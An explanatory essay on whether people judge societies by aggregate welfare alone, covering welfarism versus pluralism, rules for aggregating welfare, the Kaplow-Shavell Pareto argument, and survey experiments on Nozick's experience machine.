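# Experimental Evidence on Whether People Judge Societies by Aggregate Welfare Alone

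## What judging a society by welfare alone means

Welfarism is the view that the value of a society depends only on how well its members' lives go. On this view, freedom, truth and desert matter only because of how they affect people's lives. Much of economics assumes this view, and philosophers have debated it for decades. Researchers have also described imagined societies to ordinary people and asked them which is better.

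Suppose the members of two such societies are equally happy. In one, people choose their own work, read what they like and can vote the government out. In the other, officials assign jobs and censor the newspapers, and nobody votes. If most people who read the two descriptions say the free society is better, they may still be judging by welfare alone, rather than valuing freedom for its own sake. Some may doubt that people under censorship would really stay so happy. Others may think that a life without freedom is worse for the person living it, even if that person feels happy. Someone rejects welfarism only if they accept that people in both societies are equally happy and have equally good lives, and still prefer the free one.

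### What makes a life go well

Welfare, or well-being, is what is good *for* a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, but that leaves open whether giving was good for the giver.

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. Hedonism is the view that welfare consists only of pleasant and unpleasant experience. It is appealing because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who gets no enjoyment from it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives people any pleasant experiences they like, none of them real. Desire theories equate welfare with getting what one wants, so a person who wants to write a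 great novel gains nothing from merely seeming to write one. According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Philosophers often propose autonomy, which roughly means living one's life according to one's own judgment, as an item on the list.

These theories disagree about the two societies. A hedonist will say that their members are equally well off because they are equally happy. A desire theorist has to know whether the citizens of the unfree society want to be free, which is a problem because people may have stopped wanting what they cannot have. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982) pointed out that a person under a harsh regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience to think of it. Some desire theorists therefore look to what people would want if they had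 full information. Anyone whose list of goods includes autonomy will say that the unfree citizens are worse off, even if they are just as happy. So "equally happy" means "equally well off" only if hedonism is true, and most people who take part in experiments have not committed themselves to hedonism.

### From single lives to a whole society

A society's welfare profile lists the welfare level of each of its members. Welfarism is the view that this profile is all one needs to know to say how good the society is. Sen (1979) stressed in *Equality of What?* that welfarism is a weaker claim than utilitarianism, because it leaves open how to judge a society from those welfare levels. Pluralism about societies is the opposing view that something besides the profile also makes a society better or worse.

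Amartya Sen's way of dividing up utilitarianism, which he and Bernard Williams set out in their 1982 introduction, separates three claims that people tend to swallow or reject together:

- *Consequentialism*: choose actions by the states of affairs they lead to.
- *Welfarism*: assess states of affairs by the welfare of the people in them.
- *Sum-ranking*: to compare two states of affairs, add up the welfare in each.

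Consequentialism is a claim about what to do, so it matters least here. A person who refuses to kill one stranger to save five may still agree that a world with five survivors is better than a world with one. Such refusals are therefore poor evidence about how people rank societies.

The other two claims differ in how much information they discard, which Sen and Williams describe as a loss in stages. Welfarism reduces everything one might know about a society of *n* people to *n* numbers. Adding those numbers leaves a single total that doesn't show who had what. Sen and Williams complain that people then count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption.

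### Four ways to rank societies by their profiles

Aggregate welfare is a single figure computed from the profile. Let $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$ be the welfare levels of the *n* members. Four rules come up again and again:

- Total: $w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n$
- Average: $(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)/n$
- Priority-weighted sum: $g(w_1) + g(w_2) + \dots + g(w_n)$
- Maximin: $\min(w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n)$, the welfare of the worst-off member

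Philosophers call ranking by the first figure totalism and ranking by the second averagism. In the third figure, $g$ is a strictly increasing and strictly concave function, so more welfare always raises the score, but each further unit raises it by less than the one before. If $g$ is the square root, for example, raising someone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, while raising someone from 9 to 10 adds about 0.16. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) treats ranking by the third figure as a family of rankings, one for each choice of $g$.

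Here are three tiny societies, with the square root as $g$:

| Society | Welfare profile | Total | Average | Priority-weighted sum | Worst-off member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 4 | 104 | 52 | 12 | 4 |
| B | 49, 49 | 98 | 49 | 14 | 49 |
| C | 36, 36, 36 | 108 | 36 | 18 | 36 |

Each of the four measures gives a different ranking. The order is C, A, B by the total; A, B, C by the average; C, B, A by the priority-weighted sum; and B, C, A by maximin.

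A has a higher total than B and, because each has two members, a higher average too. The two measures differ only on C, where a third life adds 36 to the total but lowers the average. The square root reverses the order of A and B because a unit gained by the person at 4 counts for much more than a unit lost by the person at 100.

Each rule can give results that are hard to accept. The priority-weighted sum ranks fifteen people at a welfare level of 1 above B, by 15 to 14, even though their total welfare is 15 and B's is 98. Dividing the score by the number of people removes this result. Under maximin, the size of the better-off person's loss makes no difference, and neither does the number of people who lose. Sen noted that a rule of this kind ranks the profile (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1).

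For societies of the same size, the total and maximin are two ends of one scale. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, connect them with the formula $-\sum_i e^{-\gamma w_i}$. Its ranking approaches that of the total as $\gamma$ shrinks towards zero, and that of maximin as $\gamma$ grows. A welfarist can therefore give slight, strong or overwhelming priority to the worst off.

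One can tell how evenly a society spreads welfare from its welfare levels alone, so a welfarist can care about equality, even though people tend to mention it alongside freedom and desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on prioritarianism reports a theorem about welfarist rankings that have no sudden jumps and that favour shifting welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person when the gap shrinks and nobody else is affected. Any such ranking is equivalent to scoring each society by its total welfare minus some measure of inequality. So a person who picks B over A may be averse to inequality, and the choice is no evidence that they reject welfarism. By contrast, one cannot tell from a list of welfare levels whether a society lets its citizens vote.

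### Why a refusal to maximise happiness is ambiguous

In one hypothetical society, eight people each have a happiness of 9 because two slaves, each with a happiness of 1, do the work. In another, ten people each have a happiness of 7 and there are no slaves. Total happiness is 74 in the slave society and 70 in the free one. A respondent who chooses the free society has rejected the option with more total happiness, and she might have done so for at least three quite different reasons.

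She may reject hedonism and think that being someone's property is bad for a person in ways their feelings don't fully reflect, so the slaves' welfare is nearer −3 than 1. If it is −3, the slave society's total falls to 66, and she can still judge societies by adding up welfare. Or she may accept that the slaves' welfare is 1 but reject simple summing, because gains and losses matter more for people who are worse off. If she adds up the square roots of welfare instead, the slave society scores 26 and the free one about 26.5, so the free society ranks higher. Or she may reject welfarism itself and hold that slavery makes a society worse even if the slaves' lives went exactly as well overall as anyone else's.

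Her answer doesn't show which of these she believes, and she may believe more than one, but only the last is pluralism about societies.

### The clean test

To isolate welfarism, an experimenter needs two societies with the same welfare profile that differ in some other respect. If people still rank one above the other, no rule for aggregating welfare can explain the ranking, because every such rule gives both societies the same score. This holds whether the rule adds, averages or weights welfare levels, or uses only the lowest.

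Pareto indifference is the principle that two alternatives are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. *In Defense of Welfarism* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2002) proves that, under two assumptions, anyone who accepts this principle must ignore all facts other than welfare, even when welfare levels differ. The first assumption is that a method of ranking must work for every possible combination of welfare levels and other facts, such as the presence of democratic institutions or a free press. The second is that the ranking of two alternatives may depend only on facts about those two. Under these assumptions, a person cannot consistently ignore freedom when comparing equally well-off societies but count it for its own sake when comparing unequally well-off ones.

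An impartial welfarist considers only the levels of welfare in a society, not who has them. Suppose a hard worker has welfare 9 and an idler has 3 in one society, while in another the idler has 9 and the hard worker has 3. An impartial welfarist treats the two profiles as the same. Anyone who thinks the first society is better because the hard worker deserves more is not judging as an impartial welfarist.

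Sen devised a famous case of this kind, which Blackorby and colleagues retell with numbers. A poor, hungry person starts with welfare 40 and a rich person with 100. A transfer of food would change these levels to 70 and 80. Now suppose that no food is transferred, but the poor person is a sadist and tortures the rich one, which also leads to 70 and 80. A welfarist who approves of the food transfer seems bound to approve of the torture as well, which most people will not do.

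Blackorby and colleagues disagreed, arguing that our horror of torture rests on beliefs about how badly it hurts people, often for years afterwards. They said the example requires us to believe that torturing someone can make up for going hungry, and that losing some food is as bad for the rich person as being on the rack. It also assumes that letting people torture each other has no wider effects. To methodologically minded readers, this reply seems more a warning about experiments than a defence of welfarism. Even if an experimenter writes that people are "equally well off", readers may still react to the situation as they imagine it.

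They also took from Robert Goodin the positive argument that if one society is better than another, it ought to be better for at least one person. Otherwise we may recommend changes that benefit nobody. Sen gave the best kind of counterexample, a claim that does not seem to be about welfare. One might say that a woman should get the same pay as the men who do the same job simply because she does the same job, and not mainly because her welfare would otherwise be lower than theirs.

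The more welfare is taken to include, the harder welfarism is to refute. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson favour a broad account, on which liberty and autonomy are among the things that make a life go well. Ng (1990) distinguished a welfarism that counts people's preferences from one that counts their happiness, and the two differ whenever somebody would give up some happiness to be free. On any of the broader accounts, the free and unfree societies from the beginning do not provide a clean test, because the experimenter has matched only their happiness. For a better test, an experimenter must either tell participants that the lives go equally well in every respect, and hope they believe it, or ask them how well off they think each society's members are.

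### How researchers put the question

Most of the experiments use one of three methods. The simplest is the vignette, a short description of one or two societies, which participants rate or compare. The experimenter can change one detail, such as whether the press is free, and keep the rest of the wording fixed. Vignettes come closest to the clean test, and the reply to Sen's torture case applies fully to them.

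Another method places participants behind a veil of ignorance, where they choose a society to live in without knowing which of its members they will be. The idea comes from John Rawls and, in a different form, from the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi. Someone with an equal chance of being any member can expect the society's average welfare, so a participant who maximises expected welfare will choose the society with the highest average. Rawls argued that people in this position would not choose to maximise the sum of welfare. Sen thought it very unclear what they would choose, and also doubted that prudence under imagined ignorance is an adequate basis for moral judgment.

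The veil also has a drawback specific to testing welfarism, because it encourages people to think about themselves. Suppose society A offers an even chance of 100 or 4, and society B offers 49 for certain. A cautious person would choose B even without any view about inequality. Likewise, someone who picks the free society from behind the veil may do so only because they expect to have a better life there.

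In the third method, researchers describe each society by a set of attributes, such as average happiness, income inequality and freedom of speech, and vary them independently across many pairs of societies. They use participants' choices to estimate how much each attribute matters when the others stay the same. They can then estimate how much happiness people would trade for a given amount of freedom, which they cannot do with a single vignette. But participants may make assumptions about what the descriptions leave out. If a profile includes average happiness but not life expectancy or trust between neighbours, a preference for free speech could partly reflect a guess that free societies also do better on those measures.

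## Three interpretations of people's answers

Welfarists think that most answers that look like evidence against their view reflect people's guesses about welfare. For example, someone who picks the society with free speech because she guesses that its people live longer is still judging by welfare. Pluralists think people value freedom and fairness for their own sake, as their answers suggest. On a third interpretation, people have no settled view about such societies until someone asks, and their answers depend largely on how the question is worded.

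### The welfarist interpretation

Welfarists have four explanations to draw on, and they can use different ones for different answers.

One interpretation is that readers don't believe the welfare figures the experimenter stipulates and quietly revise them. Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, found an example in the work of the philosopher Larry Temkin. Temkin thought most people would deny that adding many people to the better-off group of an unequal society improves its equality. Yet they might accept the same end result as an improvement if it came about by first raising most of the worse-off and then enlarging both groups in proportion. Ng suspects that readers imagine the worse-off feeling worse when they see all their fortunate new neighbours. If so, the readers are ranking a different welfare profile from the one Temkin described.

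People can doubt the experience machine in the same way. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, mentions fears that the machine will malfunction, that zealots will overrun the building, or that the scientists in charge will turn evil. Even a committed hedonist could refuse to plug in for these reasons.

Bias is another explanation. Disgust at the tank, or status quo bias (preferring the current state of affairs because it is current), may stop someone from plugging in even though she thinks life in the machine would be best for her. The same reactions may instead distort her judgment of which life is best. Asking people which life is better, rather than which they would choose, helps only with the first problem. Bramble has doubts about explaining away the judgment itself. He asks which intuitions about welfare would be left to build a theory on if we discarded all those that come from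 our desires or our evolutionary history.

The explanation that matters most to Ng is that people follow rules that usually promote welfare. He supports most familiar rights, and thinks it may even be good politics to treat them as sacred, because that too promotes welfare. His test is to keep asking why a right matters. Someone might say that free speech matters because it deters dictators, and Ng would then ask why we should deter them. He believes most people will eventually give an answer about welfare. He also points out that rights conflict. When a Melbourne radio station sacked a broadcaster for racist comments, its spokesman accepted free speech but said it had limits. Ng argues that we can set those limits consistently by considering the damage to welfare.

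Ng treats knowledge similarly. He considers a rich people and a poor people on planets light years apart, who can neither help each other nor learn anything useful from each other. Finding out about each other would make both miserable, so Ng says the knowledge would be bad. A pluralist can agree, but hold that knowledge is still good in itself and that the misery outweighs this good. Ng replies that he would call the knowledge bad however small the net loss of welfare, which restates his view more than it argues for it.

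Ng also concedes that most people who accept a right, including those who first accepted it for the sake of welfare, come to value it for its own sake. These people will sincerely give a pluralist's answers, even if Ng has correctly explained how they came to value the right. The law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2000), in *Principles of Fairness Versus Human Welfare*, similarly trace the appeal of fairness to useful social norms, to its role as a proxy for other goals, and to people's taste for it. They conclude that fairness should have no independent weight in legal policy. That is a claim about what we ought to value, so it is compatible with most people valuing fairness for itself.

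The remaining explanation is that people count freedom and truth as part of welfare, so they think unfree or deluded people are worse off, however cheerful they are.

Welfarists disagree about whether strange imaginary cases are a fair test. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that just knowing a small minority is there upsets them. Adding up welfare might then favour removing the minority. Chang (2000) discusses the philosopher R. M. Hare's reply in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. Hare called such cases fantastic and argued that our ordinary principles are for practical use and needn't fit situations we will never meet. Chang answers that nobody's hatred has to be fantastically intense, because the majority can be made larger instead. If removing one person lowers that person's welfare by 50 units and raises each bigot's by a hundredth of a unit, 5,001 bigots are enough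 for total welfare to rise. (A welfarist who gives priority to the worst off can avoid this result.) Ng, who doesn't use Hare's defence, holds that ultimate principles must apply in every conceivable case, so he can't dismiss a counterexample for being hypothetical.

### The pluralist interpretation

Sen objects to welfarism because of the information it excludes. He starts from a passage in which John Rawls considers people who enjoy discriminating against others. If only welfare counts, their enjoyment must be counted along with everyone else's. Rawls held that such pleasure is wrong in itself. Sen points out that one can reject welfarism without going that far, by ignoring the pleasure or counting it for a little less than an equally intense pleasure from food or work. He also gives the case of a sadist who gains as much from torture as from a transfer of food. The welfare levels are the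 same in both cases, but most of us still want to know where the welfare came from.

Sen uses "utility" to mean pleasure or the satisfaction of desire, and he describes two ways of going beyond it. One is to say that a person's welfare depends partly on objective facts, such as whether she is hungry, cold or oppressed. Sen counts this as a rejection of welfarism, but on a broader account of welfare it is a view about what makes lives go well. The other is to say that some claims don't depend on anyone's welfare, however broadly we understand it, and this is pluralism about societies. Sen's example is exploitation. Workers who object to it may mean that they deserve what they have produced, rather than that exploitation makes their lives worse. He adds that claims like this, and the demand for equal pay for equal work, have mattered a great deal in social movements, and he finds it hard to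 believe that they were only a means to greater welfare.

Sen argues that need can differ from welfare too. A disabled person may be no less happy than anyone else because he has a jolly disposition, or expects his reward in an afterlife. He would then have no special claim to help under a rule based only on happiness. Sen thinks such a rule leaves out part of what we mean by need.

Pluralists can care a great deal about welfare, so a respondent who gives up freedom for a large enough gain in happiness may still be a pluralist.

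Robert Nozick's case for this interpretation begins with individual lives. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he gives three reasons for refusing to plug into the machine: we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them; we want to be a certain sort of person; and we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. In 1989 he added that we want to choose freely, not just seem to. He also described a man who is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, while his critics secretly laugh at him, his wife is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few of us would wish such a life on our own children, however good it felt. According to Nozick, the man wants what he believes about his life to be true, and not only to enjoy believing it.

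All this challenges hedonism more than welfarism, since a welfarist can count contact with reality as part of welfare. Nozick comes closer to judging societies when he imagines a machine that gives everyone coordinated parts of a shared illusion. He finds this perhaps less objectionable, but still objectionable. A welfarist can still reply that each person in the machine has a worse life.

### Answers constructed by the question

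Some psychologists, including Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, have argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of reporting one they already have. This seems especially likely with questions about imaginary societies, because hardly anyone has compared a million people whose happiness is 9 with ten million whose happiness is 6, or knows what a happiness of 6 would be like.

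So a participant has to work out an answer on the spot, using whatever the description brings to mind. She may focus on the word "slave", the larger of two numbers, or whether the text presents a lack of freedom as a recent loss or as the way things have always been. With different wording, she would think of different things and might give the opposite answer just as sincerely. If this is right, she has no real theory of a good society, so it is a mistake to ask which answer expressed it.

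The literature on the experience machine contains hints of this. Bramble discusses the worry that people who imagine plugging in can't separate their own welfare from other matters, such as the friends they would leave behind or whether leaving them would be wrong. He reports that most commentators think people can, but says the matter is hardly resolved. Nozick asks readers who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse was to refuse, before they reasoned that only experiences could matter. A reader who did first want to refuse has given two answers to the same question within a minute or so. Nozick takes the first more seriously because the second comes from applying the theory he wants to test. On the third interpretation, neither answer is more truly her view than the other.

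This interpretation differs from the welfarist's appeal to bias. If bias hides a settled concern for welfare, answers should converge on the society with the better welfare profile as researchers remove sources of bias. If people construct their answers, they have no settled view for those answers to converge on. But some sensitivity to wording isn't enough to establish the third interpretation, because even people with firm views answer a little differently when the question changes. Changes in wording would have to reverse people's rankings of the societies, or come close.

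### Kaplow and Shavell's argument

Suppose people do have settled views, and that some of these are pluralist. Kaplow and Shavell (2004), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, defended a proof, first published in 2001, that such views violate the Pareto principle. In the version they use, if everyone is better off in one state of affairs than in another, the first is better. This is a weak requirement because it does not apply if even one person loses.

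Let $F$ be a rule that assigns a score to every possible state of a society. Suppose $F$ is not welfarist. Then there are two states, $x$ and $y$, such that each person is as well off in $x$ as in $y$, but $F(x) > F(y)$.

1. Pick something that everyone is better off having more of, such as money. Let $y_\varepsilon$ be the same as $y$, except that each person has a small extra amount $\varepsilon$ of it.
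2. Everyone is better off in $y_\varepsilon$ than in $y$. Since each person's welfare is the same in $x$ as in $y$, everyone is also better off in $y_\varepsilon$ than in $x$.
3. If $F$ is continuous in this good, a small enough change in the amount changes the score as little as we like. So we can choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that the score of $y_\varepsilon$ is still below that of $x$.
4. $F$ therefore ranks $x$ above $y_\varepsilon$, although every single person is worse off in $x$.

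Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 7, and someone scores a society by adding up welfare and giving 5 extra points for a free press. The society scores 75 with a free press and 70 with a censored one. If everyone's welfare under censorship rises to 7.1, the censored society scores 71, so the free one still ranks higher even though everybody in it is worse off. The censored society ranks higher only when the gain exceeds 0.5 each. With a smaller bonus for the free press, a smaller gain would be enough, but any bonus above zero means that some gains are too small to change the ranking.

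The proof requires a good from which everyone benefits and a score that doesn't jump when people get slightly more of it. Because each state has one fixed score, the ranking of two states can't depend on what other options are available. The two states in the proof also have the same population. To apply the proof to societies with different members, we must also assume that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare.

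Marc Fleurbaey, Bertil Tungodden and Howard Chang objected that welfarism usually means something stronger in social choice theory, the formal study of collective decisions. A rule might depend only on welfare within each society, yet combine welfare levels differently in different societies because of other facts about them. Kaplow and Shavell agreed that ruling this out requires further assumptions, but they thought this didn't matter because familiar ideas of fairness are not rules of this kind. For example, people who believe that the punishment should fit the crime are not indifferent between a regime where punishments always fit and one where they never do, even if everyone is equally well off in both.

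### How pluralists reply

Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, showed that a pluralist can keep the Pareto principle by giving up continuity. The simplest way is to use fairness only as a tiebreaker. Applied to freedom, this means ranking societies by total welfare and putting the free society first when the totals are equal. A society with a free press then ranks above a censored one if everyone in both has a welfare of 7, but below it if everyone under censorship has 7.0001. This ranking is consistent, but it gives freedom almost no weight and seems unlikely to describe anyone who cares about freedom.

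Chang prefers a theory on which everyone has a right to the fairest available option, and can waive it. Society chooses a different option if everyone prefers it, and the fairest one if people's interests conflict. Kaplow and Shavell objected that even a tiny saving in administrative costs could then outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replied that this happens only when everyone agrees to the change.

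Chang's theory also allows the ranking of two options to depend on a third, which Kaplow and Shavell called absurd. Chang defends this with an example from Sen, in which a prude, P, and a less inhibited person, L, have one copy of a scandalous book. P would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let L enjoy it. L would most like P to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each may decide whether he reads it, P declines and L reads it, yet both would prefer that P read it instead. On Chang's theory, P may waive his right not to read the book, but he has a reason to do so only if L could otherwise get it. So whether P reading the book ranks above nobody reading it depends on whether L could get it.

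Sen denied that a unanimous preference must always be followed, although he granted that there is something central in the idea that a community can't reject what all its members prefer. A pluralist who follows him can accept Kaplow and Shavell's conclusion and say that a free press, if it matters in itself, may be worth a very small loss to everyone. This is the same choice as preferring a society in which everyone is worse off, but it sounds much less alarming when described this way.

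None of this shows that people judge by welfare alone. Kaplow and Shavell say that non-welfarist principles are common among the public, but think people should give them up. But their argument suggests a useful follow-up question. After someone chooses the free society at equal welfare, the experimenter can make everyone in the unfree society slightly better off and ask again. Someone who uses freedom as a tiebreaker should switch at once, while someone who trades it off against welfare should keep choosing the free society until the gain is large enough. A welfarist who never believed the two societies were equally well off will also switch only after a large enough gain, so the experimenter can't tell these two people apart by when they switch.

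### What each interpretation predicts

The interpretations' predictions differ most when the societies being compared have the same welfare but differ in some other way. Questions about population size are poorly suited to distinguishing welfarism from pluralism, because both are compatible with ranking societies by total welfare, average welfare or some other rule. The same person may also fit different interpretations on different topics, for example by holding a firm view about slavery but improvising one about population size.

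| Topic | Welfarist | Pluralist | Constructed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience machine | Refusals fall as doubts and biases disappear; those who still refuse think life inside goes worse | Some people refuse even if they accept that life inside would go just as well | Refusals rise and fall with how the question presents the choice |
| Population size | Rankings follow some rule for combining welfare levels | Much the same, unless the societies also differ in something like freedom | People favour the total or the average, whichever the wording makes easier to notice |
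| Distribution | People may prefer equality, but how an unequal spread arose makes no difference | The same unequal spread seems worse if it arose unfairly | Aversion to inequality changes with the format and the labels |
| Need and desert | Need matters only through its effect on welfare, and desert has no weight of its own | People favour the needy or deserving even when the welfare figures give no reason to | Words such as "need" and "earned" change answers when the facts stay the same |
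| Freedom | The preference for a free society disappears once people believe that lives go equally well in both | The preference remains, and may survive a small gain for everyone in the unfree society | The preference depends on whether the wording draws attention to freedom or to happiness |

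## Why people refuse the experience machine

Most people who read about Robert Nozick's experience machine say they would stay out of it. For more than thirty years, philosophers treated this reaction as close to a refutation of hedonism, mostly without surveying anyone. Since 2010, a few experimenters have surveyed people using different versions of the story and found that the size of the majority against the machine depends heavily on the version.

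In Nozick's first version, from 1974, the customer floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, and plugs in for two years at a time. In 1989 Nozick made the choice permanent and removed several reasons for refusing. The customer forgets having plugged in, so the thought that a machine produced her pleasure can't spoil it. Anyone who likes uncertainty can have some programmed in. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else may use one too, so nobody has to stay behind to help others.

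### From refusal to the falsity of hedonism

The argument against hedonism runs like this:

1. Life in the machine would contain more pleasure than the reader's present life.
2. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for the reader.
3. Most readers prefer their real life all the same.
4. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for them in itself.
5. So hedonism is probably false.

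Some philosophers have wanted a stronger argument, that reality must be valuable because nearly all reasonable people value it. Lorenzo Buscicchi's *The Experience Machine*, an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that this doesn't follow. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about wealth isn't making a mistake. The weaker argument avoids this problem, but it depends on its claim about the best explanation for people's refusal. If they refuse for some other reason, their refusal is poor evidence about what is good for them.

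Distrust of the machine and status quo bias are two reasons people refuse to plug in. A hedonist can even explain some refusals by people's wish to feel good, since plugging in may itself be distressing. Nozick told readers to disregard this distress because years of bliss would outweigh it. But people put off going to the dentist to avoid brief discomfort, so the distress may still influence readers despite his instruction.

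### What refusers say

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, surveyed four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios, made a choice and gave a reason. Of the 79 who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality. The philosophy and marketing students didn't differ significantly.

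Many of the refusers' reasons had little to do with the value of reality. About a third of refusers showed what philosophers call imaginative resistance, meaning they rejected something they were supposed to assume in the story. For example, they worried that the machine would break down or fail to provide the promised experiences. Some said they had responsibilities to others. Another 9% thought that coming out every two years would be depressing. A hedonist could refuse for that reason too, but it does not apply to the 1989 version.

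Weijers also attributed 10% to overactive imagination, where people add features the author never intended. Some of these students had called the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi reasonably objects that Nozick himself gave the machine's artificiality as one reason for refusing it. Someone who calls the machine unnatural may be put off by the science fiction, or may mean that she wants a real life.

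Some philosophers also doubt that the customer would survive in the machine. Ben Bramble worried that it might replace her consciousness with somebody else's, in which case she would be wrong to expect any benefit. Christopher Belshaw pointed out that an ordinary person would find it odd to suddenly write as well as Proust and rush up mountains. To keep her from getting suspicious, the machine would have to change her psychology so much that it is doubtful she would still be the same person. Buscicchi counts both worries as imaginative resistance, because the story implies that the customer survives. That may be right, but the worries don't contradict anything Nozick explicitly stipulated.

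### Telling people they are already inside

In 1994, Adam Kolber proposed reversing the question by asking people whether they would leave an experience machine they were already in. De Brigard (2010) ran the experiment in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, with 24 students in each condition. Participants were asked to imagine being told that they had been connected by mistake, in place of somebody else. They could stay, in which case the staff would erase their memory of the conversation, or return to their real lives.

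The versions differed in how they described life outside the machine. When real life was in a maximum security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 50% when it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Another version told participants only that life outside was not at all like the life they had known, and 59% chose to stay.

De Brigard attributes these refusals to status quo bias. People tend to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain, so they turn down changes they would have no reason to undo if someone else had made them. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, cites some standard evidence for this bias. Experimenters rewarded students with either a mug or a chocolate bar, chosen at random, then offered a free swap. About half should have swapped if they were choosing by taste alone, but only about 10% did. In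 another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had cheaper, less reliable service and the other had more expensive, more reliable service. About 60% of each group preferred what they already had, while 6% preferred what the other group had.

The prison result is the least useful of De Brigard's results, although it is quoted most because only 13% chose reality, compared with 84% in Weijers's test of Nozick's original scenario. A prisoner's life is both unfamiliar and miserable, so a hedonist would stay in the machine even without status quo bias. De Brigard also never gave his students Nozick's scenario, so part of the gap between 13% and 84% may come from differences between his students and Weijers's participants.

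The Monaco version is more telling because a rich artist's life in Monaco is real, and most people would expect it to be more pleasant than their own. People who want pleasure and people who want a real life would both have reason to leave, yet half the students stayed. With 24 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 69%, but even 31% would need explaining, and the obvious explanation is attachment to the life one knows.

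Such an attachment may not be a bias. Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that De Brigard's students would lose everyone they knew by leaving the machine, whereas Nozick's original story is much vaguer about what happens to a customer's relationships. The reversed story therefore changes both the status quo and the fate of the reader's friends. Smith ran his own surveys in two countries, with a wider range of people than students. In a version that stressed having to start a new life in reality, 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's similar scenario. Weijers accepted that the loss of relationships may make De Brigard's evidence for status quo bias look stronger than it is, but thought a substantial effect would remain after correcting for this. He also took the similarity of the two figures as a sign that students answer much as other people do, though a single comparison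 is weak evidence for that.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion explain why people refuse the experience machine. He points to users of the virtual world Second Life who find meaning in simulated experiences.

### Removing one reason at a time

The reversed story has an obvious flaw as a neutral test, because it makes the machine the status quo. If people cling to what they have, they will now be biased in favour of the machine. Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it, and changed Nozick's story in stages. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, gives the size of each step:

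| Change to the story | What the change should remove | Rise in support for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| From Nozick's wording to a rewritten choice for oneself | Distrust of the machine, duties to others and similar side issues | 16 points |
| From oneself to a stranger | Attachment to one's own present life | 12 points |
| From an ordinary stranger to one who has already spent half his life in a machine | The stranger's own status quo | 12 points |

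In the last version, a stranger called Boris has just learned that he has been switching between reality and a machine all his life without noticing, spending half his time in each. He must now choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. The 77 students who read this had to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, assume that the machines always work perfectly, and say what is best for Boris himself. About 55% chose the machine for him, compared with the 16% who would plug into Nozick's machine.

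If the stranger version differs from the self version only in whose life is at stake, then people's attachment to their own lives accounts for the 12-point difference. An earlier run of the survey, in 2011, supports the size of the last step in the series. In that run, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris who had lived half his life in each world, and 48% of 93 chose it for an ordinary stranger. The difference was again 12 points, though only at the edge of statistical significance.

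The 2011 version also told readers that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions. Weijers later changed this so that they only *felt* as if they did. Support for putting the half-and-half Boris in the machine was about six points lower with the new wording, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Concern for real autonomy therefore didn't dominate the students' answers.

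However, the last step changed more than the status quo. Readers of that version also learned that nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had come from the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones from reality. Some of the 12 points may therefore come from people responding to how much happiness was at stake, rather than to the change in the status quo.

The series undermines the old argument more than it supports hedonism. If everyone were a hedonist and bias explained the refusals, nearly everyone should have picked the machine once the bias was gone. Instead, the students split roughly evenly, with 45% choosing a less pleasant life for Boris, presumably because it was real. Weijers concluded that his improved scenario gives no strong evidence either way.

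### Pills and philosophers

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tried another way of making the offer less strange. When people read a short version of the original story, 71% refused the machine. Only 47% refused an "experience pill" that produces similar pleasure but lets the user stay in the real world.

Swallowing a pill is more familiar than lying in a tank for life, so part of the 24-point difference may reflect dislike of the apparatus. But the pill also removes the deception. Someone who takes it still sees her actual husband and does her actual job, but feels better about them than the facts warrant. Buscicchi therefore thinks the two offers shouldn't be compared at all, because people give up appropriate feelings if they take the pill and reality if they enter the machine. This seems to be a sound objection to using the pill as evidence for status quo bias.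 The result also somewhat supports Nozick, since people were more willing to accept artificial pleasure when they could keep their contact with the world.

The third offer in the study was a functioning pill, which the BBC's *'Experience machines'* (2024) describes as enhancing a person's capabilities without altering their perception of reality. The comparison is useful because people who object to any artificial improvement should refuse this pill too, whereas wanting to do things for real is no reason to refuse it.

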